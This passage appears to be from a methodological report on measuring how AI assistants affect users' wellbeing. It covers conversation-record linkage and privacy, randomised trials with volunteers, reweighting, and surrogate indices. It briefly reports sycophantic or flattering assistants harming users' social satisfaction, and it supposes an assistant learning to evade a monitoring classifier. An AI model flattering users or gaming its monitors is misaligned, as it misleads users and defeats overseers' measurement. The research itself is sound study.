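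Differentially private summaries can show that a topic became more or less common between two dates, with the same limits as any other unlinked records. They are poor at detecting rare harms, because a keyword that appears in only a few conversations never passes the threshold. Systems without a formal privacy guarantee can be more sensitive to unusual cases, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that the aggregate summaries these systems produce can leak private details from individual conversations. Outside testers whom Anthropic engaged for its 2026 pilot reported that they could not re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not consider an attacker as capable as the one in their paper.

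### The dispute over linkage

Given these alternatives, people disagree about whether companies should keep records that link a person's conversations over months or years at all. Supporters argue that a company that doesn't link its records is choosing not to find out which users it harms, because the alternatives can miss harms that are rare or slow. If an assistant seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a study that follows 5,000 people will probably contain no case, while a service with 10 million linked users would have about 1,000. Randomised response hides rare outcomes in noise, and private summaries leave them out. A slow harm may not be visible in any single conversation. Someone who comes to believe over three months that his neighbours are spying on him may have ninety conversations that each look only slightly odd. OpenAI had to put each account's days in order to find a small group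 of users whose emotional use of ChatGPT was increasing.

Opponents of linkage argue that a lasting record of intimate conversations is itself a harm. A thief, a court or a violent partner could obtain it, and future managers could use it for something other than research. Everyone in the records bears this risk, including the great majority whom the assistant would never have hurt. A woman with a violent partner might be in more danger from a file showing that she has spent six months planning to leave than from any advice she received.

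They also argue that people disclose less when they can be identified. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention programme in the American military, used self-generated codes for this reason, citing earlier research that military personnel under-report suicidal thoughts when their answers are identifiable. Agley and colleagues cite studies in which people admitted to more stigmatised beliefs and behaviour when they were anonymous. But they also cite evidence that anonymous and merely confidential surveys give similar results. The effect probably depends on how much respondents trust the institution. Identifiability seems to have little effect on whether people respond. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* pooled seven experiments and found a difference in participation of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.4.

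These results come from surveys, in which a stranger wants the information. People who ask an assistant for help have their own reasons to be frank, so the effect might be smaller, or it might be larger because the subjects are more intimate. The effect matters for measurement as well as privacy. If half of the people with suicidal thoughts stopped mentioning them after learning that the company keeps a permanent record, mentions of suicidal thoughts would fall by half in the linked data, and an analyst might credit the assistant with the drop.

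The argument for linking everyone seems strongest for harms that develop within conversations, such as a growing delusion. A link that expires after three months might be enough to study these. The argument is much weaker for outcomes such as divorce or unemployment, which a company would learn about only if users mentioned them. For those outcomes, a few thousand volunteers with codes or study numbers can provide better evidence at less risk, unless the harm is too rare to appear among them.

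## Randomised trials with volunteers

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Within two to three weeks of talking to a chatbot, the mental health of about 6 to 8% of participants had worsened past a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same among people who had asked for advice and people randomly assigned to talk about their hobbies. Without the hobby group, a researcher might have blamed the advice.

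Researchers can set up such a comparison in three ways. They can give an assistant to some people and not to others, which would show whether people like the woman with the difficult partner do better with one than without. They can give everyone an assistant and vary how it behaves, such as whether it agrees with or questions her account. Or they can take assistants away from people who already use them.

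A trial does not strictly require linkage. Researchers need to know only which group each later answer came from, so volunteers can stay anonymous if their questionnaires carry a group label. But linking each person's final answer to her first one makes the result more precise. With n people in each group, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r between first and last answers, the typical error in the difference is about

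σ × √(2(1 − r²) / n)

In the invented trial with 500 people in each group, the assistant raised satisfaction by 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. If r is 0.8 and the researchers use it, the typical error falls from 0.13 to 0.08 points, and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35. Without the link that self-generated codes provide, they would need about 1,390 people in each group to get an interval this narrow, so the codes can save a trial a good deal of money.

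### Giving people an assistant

For *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 adults whose relationships had ended, on average, 18 months earlier. They randomly assigned 121 of them to talk for about 20 minutes with a chatbot designed to question painful beliefs about the breakup. The other 133 only filled in questionnaires.

A week later, distress among those who answered had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group, from a starting average of about 35. It had also fallen by 3.7 points among people who never used the chatbot, so a study without a comparison group might have credited the chatbot with the whole fall. Menzel and colleagues estimated the chatbot's effect at 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 7.7. After about a month the estimate was 2.9 points (0.5 to 5.3), mainly because the comparison group had continued to recover.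 *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial of a well-being app called Flourish. Students' loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but it fell more among those with the app.

The breakup trial lost a third of its participants within a week. Menzel and colleagues also sent the one-month questionnaire only to people who had finished the first day's survey. This left out anyone who had abandoned the chatbot halfway, so random assignment no longer fully protected the later comparison from bias. Because the comparison group only filled in questionnaires, the trial also can't show which part of the conversation helped, and spending 20 minutes writing about a breakup might have helped without any AI.

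Researchers can test an assistant's effect by giving the comparison group the same exercise without an assistant. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their career plans over four days, either by talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o or by writing in a plain online journal. Those who talked with GPT-4o ended up less committed to their plans. It is unclear whether this was good for them, since some people should probably drop their plans, and a follow-up after one month is too early to show how their careers turned out.

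Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose conversations also contained suggestions.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. One unit on this kind of score is usually about one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The advice changed what many people did but had no measurable effect on how they felt at follow-up, at least compared with a chat about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot,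 so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better or worse than none.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, by 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15), but participants chose whether to follow it. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group, where the gap was 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups, not comparisons between people sorted by what they chose to do afterwards.

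### Changing how the assistant behaves

The same difficulty affects the best-known result of the four-week trial that Phang and colleagues ran alongside their study of ChatGPT users. The researchers assigned each participant to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine combinations. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed the trial. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

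*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. About 327 people were assigned to each way of using ChatGPT, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations before adjusting for starting levels. The trial could therefore have missed small effects.

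People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition, had consistently worse outcomes. This does not show that more use harmed them, because the trial did not assign how much people used it. Suppose that over a month, 20 of 100 participants become 0.5 points lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and so talk to it for 15 minutes a day. The other 80 are as lonely as before and talk to it for 4 minutes a day. Loneliness will have risen by 0.5 points more among the heavy users, even if the chatbot has no effect.

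The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for events in the second week. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, so the starting level may already have included part of the effect. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some accounts a daily limit of ten minutes and others no limit.

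A March 2025 version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The comparison without this adjustment is safer, because voice itself made people use the chatbot longer. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes by text. If lonely people also use the chatbot longer, then someone who typed for 6 minutes was probably lonelier than someone who spoke for 6 minutes. Adjusting for time would then compare ordinary voice users with unusually lonely text users, and voice would look beneficial even if it did nothing.

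Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues point out that they could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season, because every group had a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations towards a trait, in this case a tendency to befriend the user. They then added or subtracted it at different strengths to produce the versions. 2,028 British adults joined the trial, and nearly all of them talked to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for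 four weeks. The researchers also assigned half of the participants to emotional topics and half to political ones.

At the end of the trial, people with the warmer versions had the same average emotional health as people with the colder ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06, from −0.11 to −0.01).

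The warmer versions did change how people felt about AI. On scales from 0 to 100, users were 6 points sadder when a week's conversations ended, and their intention to seek companionship from AI was 5.8 points higher (3.2 to 8.5). In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that tunes its assistant on first impressions could therefore make it warmer than users would want after a month.

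A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship, so the change seems to require repeated use. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks of use, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

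In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how readily an assistant agreed. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the fourth had no assistant.

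People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. People with the sycophantic assistant also came closer to preferring its advice to that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. There was no measurable drop in the time they spent with other people or in how well they felt those people understood them.

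These main results compare two assistants, so they can't show whether people who used the sycophantic one were worse off than people who used none. The neutral assistant was also unusual. The researchers had a second model remove approving language from its replies, because ordinary assistants tend to agree with users. A company that made its product less sycophantic might see a similar effect, but only if it went about as far. Participants also discussed unwise things they were considering, such as neglecting sleep, where agreement was most likely to do harm.

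### Taking the assistant away

Most potential participants already use an AI assistant, so people who have never used one are getting harder to find. Researchers who study social media have dealt with the same problem by paying users to stop for a while, a design called deactivation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to do so for one day. The one-day group was the comparison, and it had to abstain for that day so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

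Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations on their ChatGPT accounts, which would reveal use on a phone. For other assistants on other devices, the researchers had to rely on what participants told them.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. If the published p-value comes from the usual two-sided test, it implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for this difference. People in the fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and working hours did not change measurably. More than four fifths of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so any harm to their social lives probably did not come from treating it as a friend. Some wrote that they had asked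 relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to AI.

Of the people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had fully kept to the ban. Zhao and colleagues still counted the others in their assigned group. Removing them would have excluded the people who found abstaining hardest, mostly from one side of the comparison. The estimate therefore describes the effect of being asked and paid to stop. If those who broke the ban got no benefit, the effect on those who kept to it would be about −0.10 / 0.81, or −0.12.

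Two weeks after the ban ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (roughly −0.30 to −0.03). The two intervals overlap so much that the benefit may not have grown. The group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the ban. These benefits may take time to appear, or they may be partly due to chance. The result for control only just met the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

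Uneven dropout is another concern. In the fourteen-day group, 233 of 306 people (76%) answered the last survey, compared with 209 of 319 (66%) in the one-day group. Payment may explain the gap, because people could earn $80 for abstaining for fourteen days and $5.71 for abstaining for one.

Suppose that 66% of each group would have answered anyway and that the larger payment brought in another 10 or 11% of the fourteen-day group. These extra people would make up about 14% of those who answered in that group. To produce the whole difference of 0.16, they would have to be 1.2 standard deviations less lonely than the rest, even after adjustment for their loneliness at the start. That seems unlikely. A gap of 0.3 standard deviations is more plausible and would account for about a quarter of the difference. This calculation assumes that people otherwise dropped out for the same reasons in both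 groups. Worst-case bounds don't require that assumption, but they would be far too wide to show whether dropout explains the difference.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Reports of more meetings with other people reduce this concern, but they also came from the participants. This kind of trial also measures what happens when an established user stops, which may differ from what would have happened if she had never started. A person who has relied on ChatGPT for three years may have lost touch with colleagues she used to ask for help, and two weeks may not be enough to re-establish contact.

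### From volunteers to people who refuse tracking

Everyone in these trials had agreed to let researchers follow them. Some people use an assistant without an account, or run one on their own laptop, because they don't want anyone to follow them.

| Trial | Volunteers | Assigned use | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 recruits | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | 39% |
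| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | 90% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults | 12 conversations in three weeks, or none | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British adults | One 20-minute conversation | About 95% |
| Menzel and colleagues | 254 adults after a breakup | One 20-minute conversation, or none | 67% after a week |
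| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | None for fourteen days or one day | 80%, and 71% two weeks later |

Eligibility rules excluded many ordinary users before the trials began. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and required volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, use the Chrome browser, and accept $40 a week for giving up AI. People who depend on an assistant may have refused that amount, so the trial probably missed those for whom losing it would matter most. People who objected to software inspecting their list of conversations would also have stayed away.

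Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. matched their samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the samples may still be atypical in other ways. All their participants came from Prolific, the paid research site that also supplied participants for the Character.AI study. People who answer questionnaires for money are presumably more willing to share details of their lives than someone who opens a private window to ask about leaving her partner.

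Payment also affects what people do once they have joined. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial received $100 for completing it and used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to an assistant for two hours every night. Payment keeps people talking to an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned after a day, so an average effect in a trial includes many people who would never have chosen the product.

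People may also behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. A volunteer may leave out an affair or a drinking habit that she would mention in an untracked chat, which would change the assistant's advice. Researchers also have a duty to protect volunteers, so the assistants in trials are safer than some that people use at home, such as unfiltered models run on their own computers. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the advice with caution, and their software replaced any reply that a classifier flagged as harmful. They estimate that about 1% of participants, or 22 people, would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

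The trials were also short. In the trials listed in the table, no one used an assigned assistant for more than four weeks, and the Flourish trial lasted no longer than a semester, while many people have now used an assistant for years. An average harm of 0.04 standard deviations a month would fit within Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health, and if it continued at that rate, it would add up to almost a full standard deviation after two years. But effects can fade, as the chatbot's advantage did in the breakup trial. The short trials don't show whether such a harm would accumulate or fade, although researchers can use their data to test whether early measures predict later ones.

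### Reweighting a trial to a target population

Researchers can correct for some differences between volunteers and the people they want to know about, called the target population. They divide the volunteers into groups by a trait, estimate the effect in each group, and average the effects using the groups' shares in the target population instead of their shares in the trial. If sg is the share of the target population in group g, and eg is the effect in that group, then

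average effect in the target population = Σ (sg × eg)

In an invented example, 80% of a trial's volunteers use assistants mainly for work and 20% mainly for personal matters. Giving up assistants lowers loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations in the first group and 0.30 in the second. The average reduction in the trial is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.10. If untracked users are split evenly between the two groups, the estimated reduction for them is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.18.

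This is equivalent to giving each work user a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each personal user a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The unequal weights cost precision, because the result now depends heavily on 125 people. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it comes to 400 instead of 625.

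Researchers also need to estimate the shares in the target population. Unlinked records can help, since a classifier can label sessions as work or personal without identifying the users, but researchers would first have to convert shares of sessions into shares of people. They could also ask about age or loneliness in a short anonymous questionnaire at the end of a session. Researchers can use a trait only if they have measured it in both the trial and the target population.

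Reweighting fails when the people who stayed out differ in ways that nobody measured. Suppose that half of the untracked personal users hide their chats from a controlling partner and have nobody else to confide in. Losing the assistant would make them lonelier, by 0.20 standard deviations. They make up a quarter of the target population, and none of them joined the trial. The true average is then

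0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × (−0.30) + 0.25 × 0.20 = −0.05

The reweighted estimate was more than three times as large. If all the untracked personal users were in this position, the true average would be about +0.08, and giving up assistants would make untracked users lonelier on average. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the wrong estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Weighting volunteers to match the target population cannot account for people who refuse to be tracked. No volunteers refuse, so the weight for people who do would be their share of the target population divided by zero. Researchers can estimate the effect on these people only by assuming that they respond to an assistant in the same way as volunteers of the same age, with the same habits and other characteristics.

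They can at least calculate how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The error is the missing people's share of the target population multiplied by the difference between the effect on them and the effect on the volunteers who stand in for them. In the example it is 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.13. For a quarter of the population to cancel the estimated benefit, the effect on them would have to differ from the effect on those volunteers by 0.70 standard deviations, much more than any of the trials found for loneliness.

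Researchers could also recruit people who would almost refuse to take part. They could offer one form of the trial with a browser extension and named payments, and another in which volunteers use a self-generated code and report their own use. If the effect was the same among people who would accept only the anonymous form as among those who would accept the other, it would be more plausible that it also holds for people who would accept neither. Randomly varying the payment would provide a similar test, because a higher offer brings in people who would have turned down a lower one. If the benefit of giving up AI shrank as the payment rose, researchers should expect it to be smaller still among people whom no payment would persuade.

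## Predicting long-run effects from short-term measures

The trials with volunteers lasted weeks or months, but many of the outcomes that matter take years to appear, and by then the company has replaced the version of the assistant it tested. Doctors have a similar problem with cancer drugs. They may check whether the tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Tumour size is then a proxy, something researchers can measure now and take as a sign of an outcome they have not measured.

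A surrogate is a proxy through which the treatment's whole effect on the later outcome passes. Single measures rarely meet this condition, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) mentions applications including free college tuition and changes on Twitter.

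### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two groups of people. In the first, researchers assign a treatment at random and record short-term measures, but don't yet know the later outcome. In the second, they know both the short-term measures and the later outcome, and don't need a record of the treatment. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, give the example of a cash payment to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether it will help the children finish high school, but they have only the children's enrolment, test scores and height at age ten. They can use data on other children, followed from ten to eighteen, to learn how these measures predict graduation.

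Write s for a person's short-term measures. In the second group, researchers estimate

h(s) = average later outcome among people with measures s

They then calculate h(s) for everyone in the experiment, and

predicted effect = (average h(s) with the treatment) − (average h(s) without it)

The prediction is right under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. The short-term measures must account for everything the treatment does to the later outcome. And h must be the same in both groups, so that children with the same measures at ten are equally likely to graduate in either. Athey and colleagues show that researchers can't use the two sets of data to refute these assumptions taken together, because they never see the treatment and the later outcome for the same person.

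Even a broad set of measures can fail to account for the whole effect. The payment might improve social skills, which nobody measured. Or a hidden cause might affect both the measures and the outcome. If the children of ambitious parents score higher and graduate more often, some of the gap in graduation between high and low scorers is due to the parents. A payment that raises scores would then raise graduation by less than h predicts.

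*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes create this problem even when every effect of the treatment passes through the short-term measures. This can produce a surrogate paradox, where, for example, a change to a website increases short-term engagement but makes people more likely to leave in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes correcting for the hidden cause by using other recorded variables as proxies, but researchers need suitable variables.

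Adding measures can make the assumptions more plausible. In an example by Athey and colleagues, a company judges advertisements by clicks because clicks have predicted purchases in the past. A misleading advertisement may get many clicks but sell nothing. If the company also measures how long people stay on the seller's site, it is less likely to be fooled.

### Tests against known long-run effects

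Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial of the programme began in the late 1980s, and researchers had employment records for the following nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside County as the short experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it, and set aside their later outcomes. They estimated h from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

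The programme actually raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares the index with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of data used | If the effect so far lasted | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

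With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded. Athey and colleagues report that the index also reduced standard errors by 35%. Their detailed results imply a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The index is more precise because it leaves out changes in later employment that the first six quarters can't predict. If the programme caused some of these changes, the index misses part of its effect.

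Athey and colleagues had the complete data, so they could check the assumptions. Among people in Riverside with the same first six quarters and the same background, those in the programme later worked 0.4 points more, which could easily be chance. The assumption that h is the same in Riverside as elsewhere failed. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than similar people elsewhere, so an h estimated elsewhere predicted too much work for Riverside. This barely changed the estimated effect of the programme, probably because the error raised the predictions with and without the programme equally and so cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other.

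The test was also fairly easy, because the outcome was average employment over all nine years and the first six quarters made up a sixth of that period. Without assuming that the measures captured the whole effect, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect was between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine randomised trials in development economics, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. The trials had followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each one, the researchers hid the later outcomes, estimated h from the trial's own untreated group, and compared the predictions with the real effects.

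The predictions were too low by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations on average. The real effects averaged 0.105, so the index typically captured little more than half of the benefit. The errors also varied between cases, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a single prediction could be far off. Although biased, the index estimates were more precise than those from the real long-term outcomes, with standard errors 52% as large on average.

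Bernard and colleagues think the predictions were low mainly because the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. More sophisticated prediction methods made little difference. They also didn't find smaller errors where h predicted outcomes more accurately, so predicting individuals' outcomes accurately doesn't prove that a company's index will predict effects. In their test, h came from the same trial as the people it was applied to, so researchers who borrow h from another population risk a further error.

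Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower limit on the true effect. That is sensible when the effects it misses are also benefits, as they probably were in most of these trials. This approach is less safe for an AI assistant, which may help people in one way and harm them in another.

Online platforms have tested many more changes, though over shorter periods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The participants agreed that effects rarely change sign over time.

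Changes to content quality are one exception. When Facebook removed several quality signals, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for some users, these users were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it classified as trashy, and people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. Making an assistant more flattering may similarly please people at first and disappoint them later. Also, the Netflix result concerns whether people keep using a service, and someone can use an assistant more and be worse off.

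The experts found it hard to improve on the simplest prediction, the short-run effect on the outcome itself. In California this prediction was nearly twice the true effect, but it had the right sign. Platforms mostly judge a prediction by whether it leads to the same decision as the true effect would, which is an easier test than getting the size right. For loneliness, a company could ask people after two weeks how lonely they are instead of inferring it from their conversations. This would still miss effects that take longer to appear. When ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, some benefits showed up only in the survey two weeks after the ban.

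### A prediction with the wrong sign

In an invented example, a company tests a new version of its assistant on randomly chosen users. The share who hand over personal decisions to it rises from 10% to 15%. In a followed sample that used the old version, people who handed over decisions scored 2.4 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 six months later, and the others scored 2.0. The average h(s) is then

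old version: 0.10 × 2.4 + 0.90 × 2.0 = 2.04

new version: 0.15 × 2.4 + 0.85 × 2.0 = 2.06

The company predicts that the new version will make users lonelier by 0.02 points.

Suppose the new version also encourages people to ring a friend more often, which lowers everyone's loneliness by 0.05 points but doesn't change how many people hand over decisions. The true average under the new version is then 2.01, so the true effect is −0.03. The company would reject a version that makes its users less lonely.

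When a change is permanent, it is hard to avoid effects that bypass the short-term measures. People keep using the new version after the experiment ends, and the effects of using it in the fifth month can't have passed through anything the company measured in the first week. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the method's unsolved problems.

Researchers who can't rule out a direct effect may be able to put an upper limit on its size. Athey and colleagues derive the resulting limits on the true effect. If the direct effect is at most c points in either direction, the true effect in the example lies within about c of the prediction. The company can be sure of the sign only if it has reason to believe that the direct effect is smaller than 0.02.

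A hidden cause would also distort the prediction. For example, lonely people may hand over more decisions because they have nobody else to ask. If handing over decisions adds only 0.1 points to a person's loneliness and the other 0.3 points of the gap were there before, the extra 5% of users raise average loneliness by 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005 points. The prediction of 0.02 is then four times too large. If the followed sample answered a loneliness questionnaire at the start, the company can reduce this error by comparing people who were equally lonely then.

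### Calibrating proxies in a followed sample

A company with mostly unlinked records can still use the surrogate index if a small number of users agree to be followed. A classifier labels these users' sessions for a proxy, such as handing over decisions, and the users report their loneliness six months later. The company learns h from their data. It then randomly assigns one of the two versions of the assistant to each of a much larger number of unlinked sessions, runs the same classifier on them, and applies h to the results.

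The sample followed over time can be small. Suppose it has 1,000 people, 100 of whom hand over decisions, and that loneliness has a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% interval for the 0.4-point gap in loneliness between those 100 people and the rest runs from about 0.28 to 0.52. If the unlinked sessions give a precise estimate that the share of people handing over decisions has risen by 5 percentage points, the interval for the predicted effect on loneliness runs from 0.014 to 0.026 points. A trial that measured loneliness directly would need about 72,000 people in each group to be as precise.

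Much of this precision is misleading, because the interval accounts for chance but not for false assumptions. The true effect of −0.03 in the earlier example is far outside the interval. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms have the same concern, because people can lose trust in an index when a precise prediction from it turns out to be wrong.

A single session can also fail to show that a user hands over decisions. Suppose that people who hand over decisions do so in half of their sessions, and that the company sees one session per user. The classifier flags 5% of users on the old version and 7.5% on the new one. In the followed sample, again with one session each, flagged people average 2.4. The others average 2.02, because some of them hand over decisions in other sessions. The predicted effect is 0.025 × 0.38, or about 0.01, half of what the company would have predicted if it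 had known who hands over decisions.

The followed sample can help correct this, because researchers can read all of a participant's sessions. They would find that reading one session per person identifies only half of the people who hand over decisions, so they would double the flagged share. But the new version might instead have led the same 10% of people to hand over decisions in three quarters of their sessions. The flagged share would again be 7.5%, even though nobody new had started handing over decisions. To tell these cases apart, the company also needs to follow some users of the new version.

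The most useful sample to follow is therefore a randomised one. Suppose that researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to each version for six months. Among people who hand over decisions equally often, those with the new version would be 0.05 points less lonely, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.09. The company would learn that its proxy does not capture the new version's whole effect on loneliness. The total effect would be a reduction of 0.03 points. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.05 if the researchers adjust for each person's first answer and that answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the last. By then the company would no longer need a prediction for this version, but it would know how far to trust the proxy for the next one.

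With enough such trials, researchers could learn h from experiments alone. They would compare how much each change to the assistant moved the proxy with how much it moved later loneliness. Any tendency of lonely people to hand over decisions would then no longer distort h. The workshop participants prefer this approach where possible. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary correlations gave biased predictions, some with the wrong sign. But this approach requires at least as many long trials as the index has measures, and most organisations have too few.

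Chance can also make effects on the proxy and effects on loneliness look related across trials when they aren't. If one group in a trial happens to include more lonely people, its members may hand over more decisions and be lonelier later, even if the change did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants into two halves. They estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on loneliness from the other, so the same chance imbalance can't affect both estimates.

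### What breaks the calibration

A calibration made with one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. Suppose the new version gives more careful advice, so that people who hand over decisions to it later score 2.2 on loneliness instead of 2.4. If 15% of users hand over decisions, average loneliness is 2.03, slightly below the old version's 2.04, but the old calibration still predicts an increase. Six-month outcomes take at least six months to collect, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

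Assistants can change a lot in that time. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from WildChat, to 26 models. Another model checked the replies for flattery, claims to have human feelings and similar conduct. Grok 3 broke the researchers' rules in 67.3% of checks. Grok 4.7, released within 19 months, broke them in 13.8%. Across three versions of Claude Opus from February to September 2026, the rate changed only from 30.8% to 28.6%. A calibration might therefore remain valid through several updates from one company but fail after a single update from another.

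New kinds of users can make the calibration inaccurate even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the users who were followed mostly handed over decisions about relationships, and a new shopping feature then attracts people who let the assistant choose their phone contract. The classifier flags more users and the company predicts more loneliness, but the newcomers are no lonelier than anyone else. Calibrating separately for each subject would help, as long as the company has followed enough people who ask about each one. The people who agree to be followed may also differ from those who don't. Short experiments include too many frequent users and miss everyone who didn't use the assistant during the test.

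The calibration is least reliable once a company starts optimising the assistant for the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. Sending everyone a notification every seven days would increase activity on day 7, but those who came only because of the notification might be no more likely to stay. Similarly, a company could train its assistant until the classifier flags only 5% of users instead of 15%. The old calibration would predict a fall in loneliness of 0.04 points. But if the assistant had only learned to steer people using words that the classifier doesn't recognise, loneliness would not fall.

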